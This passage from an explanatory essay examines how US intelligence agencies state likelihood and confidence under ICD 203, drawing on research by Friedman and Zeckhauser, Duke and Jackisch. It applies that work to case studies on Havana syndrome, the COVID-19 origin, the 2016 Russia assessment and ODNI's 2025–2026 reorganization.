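| Prospects for the next month | Where the estimate might end up |
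|---|---|
| No new information | 60, 70 or 80%, all equally likely |
| Small shifts | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 0% (5% chance) |
| Possibly a definite answer | 70% (50% chance), 100% (35% chance) or 0% (15% chance) |

The possible results must average 70 percent in every case, because an analyst who expects her estimate to rise should raise it now. But the cases call for different decisions. If Obama would order a raid at anything above 55 percent, waiting for more information could not change his mind in the first case. In the last case, there is a 15 percent chance that waiting would establish that bin Laden was not in the compound, and so prevent the raid.

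One objection is that analysts who know their numbers will be averaged might exaggerate them. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that analysts can already do this, and that the team leader's 95 percent may have been meant to push Obama to act. They suggest appointing someone to judge the credibility of each estimate, so that the president doesn't have to.

### What else confidence can measure

In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser keep responsiveness and add two components. The reliability of the available evidence is how far a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than prior assumptions. The range of reasonable opinion is how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability. An estimate can do well on one component and badly on another. For example, an estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculative, and people could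 reasonably disagree about it a lot, but a few more weeks of study would hardly change anyone's figure.

Reliability and disagreement don't alter the expected odds, so the case for reporting them is mainly ethical and political. A government that uses force may have to show its evidence, much as a prosecutor does. Responsiveness helps leaders decide whether to act or wait for more intelligence. In fall 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound, but by the following spring the CIA had run out of feasible ways to get it. The al-Kibar reactor was still years from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush lost little by waiting.

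The researchers surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in 2016 to see whether officials respond to these distinctions. Each person considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the probability that the intelligence was right (60 or 75 percent for the hostages' location). They also varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed with one another, and whether further work could substantially change their assessment.

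All three components affected people's answers, although the effect of reliability on support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether people wanted to gather more information first. People rated their support for waiting on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Analysts disagree | Analysts mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| New information could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
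| New information is unlikely to change it | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts made a clear difference only when new information was unlikely to help. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible two-step rule, but it fits poorly with their earlier argument. If more work won't change the estimate, disagreement isn't much of a reason to wait for that work.

They also asked 1,000 online respondents to forecast political events and rate their confidence on each of the three components. People gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For example, they thought that their forecasts of whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election rested on unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change, but that reasonable people could easily disagree.

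The professionals had read a full sentence about each component, so we can't tell from their answers how they would have interpreted "moderate confidence". Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested the standard labels in two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants. Participants read analysts' judgments about three overseas military operations, put numbers on the judgments, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw only the likelihood and confidence phrases. Others also saw a table of the likelihood ranges, a table whose ranges changed with the confidence level, or a range in the text that also changed with the confidence level.

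The numbers helped people interpret the likelihood terms, but not the confidence levels. Participants did not correctly adjust the width of their own ranges for confidence or take proper account of it in their decisions. In a third experiment, with 510 participants, Duke also told people why the analyst was uncertain, which brought their approval of an operation more closely into line with the confidence level. That is a good reason to keep the "because" in the corrected sentence about the prime minister.

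### Letting confidence change the estimate

*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, November 2026) proposes a different use for confidence. Jackisch, who works at the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, says analysts neglect base rates, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases. Under the proposal, analysts would start from the base rate and treat their own judgment as a proposed departure from it. Confidence would then determine how much of that departure to allow, based on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise and how predictable the subject is.

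A simple weighted average can illustrate the idea:

estimate = base rate + weight × (analyst's figure − base rate)

Suppose 10 percent of comparable governments fall within a year, but an analyst who follows this one closely puts the chance at 70 percent. We can average the two figures, giving the analyst's an invented weight of 0.2 for low confidence, 0.5 for moderate or 0.8 for high, and the 10 percent figure the remaining weight. The estimate is then 22, 40 or 58 percent. In ODNI's terms, the first two are "unlikely" and the last is "likely".

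Jackisch presents this as a practical rule and doesn't claim it is mathematically new. An analyst who had weighed the base rate properly wouldn't need the correction. The rule also depends on which cases the analyst considers comparable, and two analysts may choose differently. If an analyst reports low confidence beside an estimate already adjusted for it, a reader may discount the judgment a second time.

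The proposal does help with the dispute over "almost certainly". Low confidence moves an estimate toward the base rate, which may be far from 50 percent. If nearly all secret reactors in comparable countries had served weapons programs, Hayden could have been almost certain about al-Kibar with very little evidence from the site.

### Reinforce, refine, replace or do nothing

The university paper sets out four options for the intelligence community. One is to reinforce confidence levels by writing common definitions into ICD 203 and the agencies' own rules. Because earlier revisions kept meeting resistance, the paper recommends testing such guidance in a trial that is allowed to fail before making it final. This option assumes that the idea behind confidence levels is sound, which the paper questions.

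*Refining* the levels would mean rebuilding them. Some critics think the community borrowed the idea from statistics, where formulas determine a level of confidence, but didn't keep the formulas. The community could start with Friedman and Zeckhauser's components, since people can tell them apart. It could also *replace* confidence levels with another way to express uncertainty, or *do nothing*.

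The paper opens by urging serious thought about refining or replacing the levels, but it goes on to call for more study and ask its readers to vote. Duke's results suggest that reinforcing the definitions is weak on its own, because even a perfect definition is little help to a reader who sees only the word "moderate".

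## How agencies apply the scheme

The heads of the intelligence agencies have most of the responsibility for enforcing ICD 203. Each must review the agency's own analytic products against the standards, report to ODNI on those reviews every year, and ensure analysts receive annual training. Each must also name a person or office to hear analysts' complaints. Since agencies may add their own standards, two agencies can follow the directive and still mean different things by "moderate confidence".

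ODNI runs a separate review across the community. Every year it chooses certain regions or subjects, rates products on them against common criteria, and reports the findings to Congress and the agencies. It also selects good examples for training. ODNI says it evaluates hundreds of finished products, interviews senior customers and surveys analysts about objectivity.

Accuracy is one of the nine tradecraft standards, and ODNI points out that clear wording makes it possible to check a judgment later. But the directive doesn't require anyone to count how often events that analysts call "likely" happen. A reviewer can therefore confirm that an analyst used the terms correctly without learning whether her probabilities are accurate.

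Analysts who think a product is biased or politicized can go to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, a senior official who holds no other post at ODNI. Analysts at other agencies must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but ODNI's list of the ombuds's powers does not include ordering changes to a product.

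Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 intelligence professionals in work connected with a NATO research group. Respondents strongly endorsed every standard and rated their organizations' compliance as high. They supported the aims of analysis more strongly than the means of achieving them. The compliance ratings are respondents' opinions of their own workplaces, and nobody checked them against actual products. They are also hard to reconcile with the account of the former analyst in The Cipher Brief, who saw the ICD 203 framework in only a tiny percentage of assessments. This may be partly because the survey covered all the standards, while the former analyst was complaining about the likelihood scale.

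### Havana syndrome: seven agencies, two questions

In late 2016 US officials in Havana began to report sudden symptoms and strange sensations, and colleagues elsewhere later reported similar episodes. The government calls these episodes anomalous health incidents. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) found overall that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" to be responsible.

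The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) kept that finding for most of the intelligence community, but two agencies had changed their judgments on part of it. The council didn't name the agencies or say which answers to different questions came from the same agency. The table calls them A and B and pairs their answers in the way that avoids contradictions.

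| | Five agencies | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign actor caused any of the reported incidents | very unlikely | abstained | unlikely |
| A foreign actor has a weapon or device that could cause such symptoms | very unlikely | likely | roughly even chance |
| A foreign actor has used a novel weapon on some of those affected | very unlikely | roughly even chance | unlikely |
| Confidence in the overall judgment | moderate (three), moderate to high (two) | low | low |

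The update follows the rules on wording well. It uses standard terms, puts the confidence levels in separate sentences and gives the dissenting views on the first page. Readers still had to distinguish whether a weapon exists from whether anyone has used it. The Washington Times (2026) later wrongly reported that two agencies thought there was a "roughly even" chance that a foreign actor was causing the problems. Only Agency A thought that. Agency B gave the same odds that a weapon exists, but considered it unlikely that anyone had used it in these incidents.

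If both of Agency A's answers concern the same weapon, they imply that a country with the weapon had probably used it on Americans, though the update does not state this. Agency A put the chance that the weapon exists at no more than 80 percent and the chance that someone has used it at no less than 45 percent. The chance that it has been used, given that it exists, is therefore at least 0.45 / 0.80, or about 56 percent.

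An intelligence official who briefed reporters called the change "subtle". According to VOA, the official described it as a move from "unlikely with low confidence to roughly even chance with low confidence", combining the probability terms and confidence levels that the written update had kept separate. A White House spokesperson emphasized the "shift in key judgments". Readers can't tell from these terms which of them was right, because a move from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" could be as small as a fraction of a percentage point or as large as 35 percentage points.

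Critics thought the whole judgment was wrong. The chairman of a House subcommittee had already concluded in *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* (Crawford, 2024) that the 2023 assessment lacked analytic integrity. When the update appeared, Mike Turner, who chaired the full committee, called it a continuation of a cover-up and said the new intelligence should have completely changed the assessment (House Intelligence Committee, 2025).

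In June 2026 ODNI rescinded both assessments. According to KEYT, ODNI's memo accused their authors of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative analysis and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. It also accused them of limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that "relied on absence of evidence."

Absence of evidence should count for more when people have looked harder. Suppose an analyst starts at 50 percent for a foreign campaign, and investigators then find no trace of one. If they would have found a real campaign 80 percent of the time, her estimate should fall to 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17 percent, which is "very unlikely". If they would have found it only 30 percent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 41 percent, which is "unlikely". So the accusation about collection, if true, undermines the likelihood term as well as the confidence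 level.

Five agencies cited sensitive reporting that pointed away from foreign involvement, so the assessments did not rest only on a lack of evidence. All seven acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a small number of attacks, since they had not been able to examine every location. The council also asked analysts who were new to the subject how the judgment might be wrong, and they came up with four scenarios, including a covert operation that had escaped detection. This makes the charge of suppressing alternatives harder to accept for the 2025 update, at least as a description of its text. Rescinding an assessment also does not establish a new probability.

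### The origin of COVID-19

Agencies also disagreed about how the COVID-19 pandemic began, but in that case they gave the public much less information about likelihood. In the declassified 2021 assessment, the NIC and four agencies judged with low confidence that the first infection most likely came from an infected animal. The FBI judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory-associated incident was most likely. Analysts at three other agencies could not settle on either explanation. The Department of Energy later favored the laboratory explanation, with low confidence.

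"Most likely" is not on ODNI's list. It ranks one explanation above the others, and if there are only two, it could mean anything from 51 percent to 99. The public therefore had a confidence level for each agency but almost no information about how probable the agency thought its preferred explanation was. Unsurprisingly, people used the confidence level to fill the gap. But an agency that had "low confidence" in a laboratory leak still thought a leak was the most likely explanation, so someone who takes the phrase to mean that a leak is improbable has reversed the judgment. The FBI's "moderate" also doesn't mean that it gave its explanation better odds than the other agencies gave theirs. The 2021 summary added to the confusion by using "low confidence" and "probably" in a single sentence about whether the virus was genetically engineered, a combination that ICD 203 prohibits.

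In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a lab leak was a more likely origin of SARS-CoV-2 than natural spread. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025), which summarizes a report by NBC News, uses "more likely" in its headline but "likely" in its text. Under ICD 203 "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, whereas "more likely" than a natural origin has no upper limit and could mean just over 50 percent.

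According to NBC's source, the agency had no new intelligence and its analysts had reviewed what they already had. That gave critics reason to be suspicious, especially since John Ratcliffe, who had long favored the laboratory theory, released the finding in his first days as CIA director. But his predecessor had ordered the review under President Biden. ICD 203 also explicitly allows a judgment to change because of different reasoning, provided that analysts explain the change, which the public statement was too short to do.

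In March 2025 *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Germany's BND had in 2020 put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent. That estimate could be compatible with the CIA's "low confidence", which describes the evidence and doesn't narrow the probability much beyond "more than half". Both agencies might have had 80 percent in mind, since the German range doesn't describe the strength of the evidence.

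The reported range of 80 to 95 percent exactly matches ODNI's "very likely." German analysts may have estimated that range for this case, or they may have picked a phrase from a scale and someone then supplied the phrase's range. Mandel and Irwin warned of this ambiguity when they hesitated to recommend putting ranges in brackets.

### "Aspired": one judgment at two levels of confidence

*Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) is the declassified version of an assessment that the CIA, FBI and National Security Agency (NSA) completed in December 2016. Its most disputed judgment was that Vladimir Putin and the Russian government "aspired to help" Donald Trump's election chances when possible. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

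The judgment contains no likelihood term, so a reader could see that the NSA was less satisfied with the evidence, but not whether it thought the judgment was 70 or 95 percent likely to be true.

In May 2025 Ratcliffe asked the CIA's analysts to examine how the assessment was produced. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how people choose a confidence level. The first draft combined in a single finding Russia's goals of undermining faith in American democracy, damaging Hillary Clinton and helping Trump. Multiple good sources supported the first two goals, and everyone at the only coordination meeting accepted "high confidence" for them. The NSA and a few other participants objected to that level for the third because it had few sources, little corroboration and another possible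 explanation. The drafters therefore made it a separate judgment, and the NSA settled on "moderate".

The reviewers agreed with the NSA. The assessment's own annex said that high confidence generally requires high-quality information from multiple sources, but the assessment emphasized a single classified report. The reviewers did not dispute that the report was credible. A senior operations officer said of one key clause that "five people read it five ways", but after checking the raw intelligence, the reviewers thought the assessment had used the best reading. They also found that it left out some credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

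The review describes "moderate" as more consistent with ICD 203, but the directive doesn't define the confidence levels, so this conclusion rests on the annex's definition. A different definition might have supported a different level. The NIC's older text box allowed high confidence where the nature of the issue permits a solid judgment, and most analysts had reasoned that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton meant helping Trump. The review calls this reasoning plausible and sensible, but an inference. Its general lesson is that judgments from a single source warrant lower confidence. That is stricter than Friedman and Zeckhauser would accept, since one decisive source can sometimes be enough. With a disputed clause and contrary reports in the file, though, the source here doesn't look decisive, and "moderate" seems the better label.

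Several procedural failures made the problem worse. The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Most participants saw the key report only at the meeting. CIA director John Brennan had told his workforce beforehand that agency heads agreed on Russia's intent. The two leaders of the CIA's Russia center wanted to drop the judgment because it was weakly supported and the paper didn't need it.

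The agency heads also attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, over the objections of the authors and senior CIA managers. A disclaimer said the dossier had not contributed to the conclusions. But the main text referred to it in the list of support for "aspired", and the reviewers thought this presented unsubstantiated claims as evidence. House Intelligence Committee Democrats cite the review as confirmation that the dossier played no role. This is only partly right, because the reviewers reported the disclaimer but criticized how the agency heads had handled the dossier despite it.

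Both sides found support in the review. It called the assessment as a whole "defensible", found much of its tradecraft robust, and praised its clear statements of confidence. It also said that the faults in one judgment did not point to wider problems in the community's analysis. The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier called the drafting and coordination an impressive accomplishment. *Retconning 'Russiagate'* (DiResta, 2025) complains that Ratcliffe used a narrow finding about one sentence to encourage people to rewrite the history of the election.

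ODNI's leaders went much further than the CIA's reviewers. In a July 2025 release, ODNI wrote that Brennan had overruled senior CIA officers who objected that they had no "direct information that Putin wanted to get Trump elected". It also cited a House report that said the assessment contained no source in which Putin directly stated this aim. These are good reasons to lower the confidence level, but they don't show that the judgment was false. Analysts need likelihood terms because they often infer a leader's intentions from indirect evidence, and this judgment should have included one.

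### A threat assessment with few visible odds

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026, also uses none of the fourteen standard likelihood terms in its foreword or first pages on threats to the homeland. It gives no confidence levels there either, and its table of contents lists no annex explaining such language.

Much of this material doesn't need likelihood terms because it concerns things that are already happening, such as drug smuggling, or statistics, such as the number of fentanyl seizures. But it also includes a forecast that artificial intelligence and quantum computing "are expected to have a significant impact on national security", and "expected" is not on the scale. ODNI lets agencies adapt the standards to a product's purpose and audience, which presumably gives the writers of a public summary some room. The rule about likelihood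 terms is stricter, however, and requires any analytic product that expresses likelihood to use one of the two official sets.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, was just as categorical when she testified to the Senate that month. She said Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its capacity to enrich uranium since American strikes in June 2025. President Trump had said the opposite three weeks earlier, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the written threat assessment also contradicted him. Her testimony made clear where the agencies differed from the president, but a listener couldn't tell whether the agencies had watched the sites closely enough to be nearly certain or just hadn't seen any rebuilding.

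### Reorganization and political pressure

ODNI changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026, but its duties under ICD 203 stayed the same. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the NIC's acting chair and the chair's deputy, and moved the council from CIA headquarters to ODNI. A few weeks earlier, the council had judged that Venezuela's government "probably" did not have a policy of cooperating with the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting Trump's claim. ODNI said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicization of intelligence, while critics saw them as retaliation. In August Gabbard announced a plan to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent.

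She left in June 2026. Her acting successor, Bill Pulte, who had no relevant experience, removed about 50 people within days and pushed out a deputy director, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has since undone some of this. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, cites a *New York Times* report that Clayton wants to return the office to traditional functions such as coordinating the agencies, and has disbanded a team Gabbard set up to declassify old files.

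The changes have probably helped analysis within ODNI. Two Intelligence Online articles describe them. *Malgré le remaniement de l'ODNI, les tensions avec la CIA restent vives* (2026) reports that experienced and respected analysts moved into key posts after Gabbard left, and *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reports that the office's head of analysis, Trent Maul, gained new powers in October. Relations with the CIA remained tense, which matters for a reviewer who has to persuade other agencies to accept criticism of their work.

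The leadership argues that earlier analysts broke the tradecraft rules and that someone had to correct them. The CIA's review partly supports this for the "aspired" judgment, with documents and dates, but it doesn't show that analysts broke the rules more generally. The public reasons for rescinding the Havana syndrome assessments are much weaker.

The opposing view is that political pressure is now doing the damage. Brian O'Neill, a former CIA official, argues in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026) that Pulte's appointment suggested an office with a more political function. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to keep quiet. Critics quoted in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) say that Trump is dismantling much of what the government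 built after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law behind ODNI's product reviews dates from that period.

This sort of pressure is hard to document, because an analyst who decides not to write something leaves no draft for a reviewer to find. It could also occur without breaking the rules on wording. An analyst who privately thinks an event "unlikely" can call it a "roughly even chance", or lower her confidence from moderate to low, and still use a standard term and state her confidence level separately. ODNI's survey of analysts might reveal such pressure if people answer honestly. The ombuds might too, but is supervised by ODNI's deputy director for mission integration, who answers to the Director of National Intelligence. A complaint about pressure from the director would therefore go to someone two levels below him.
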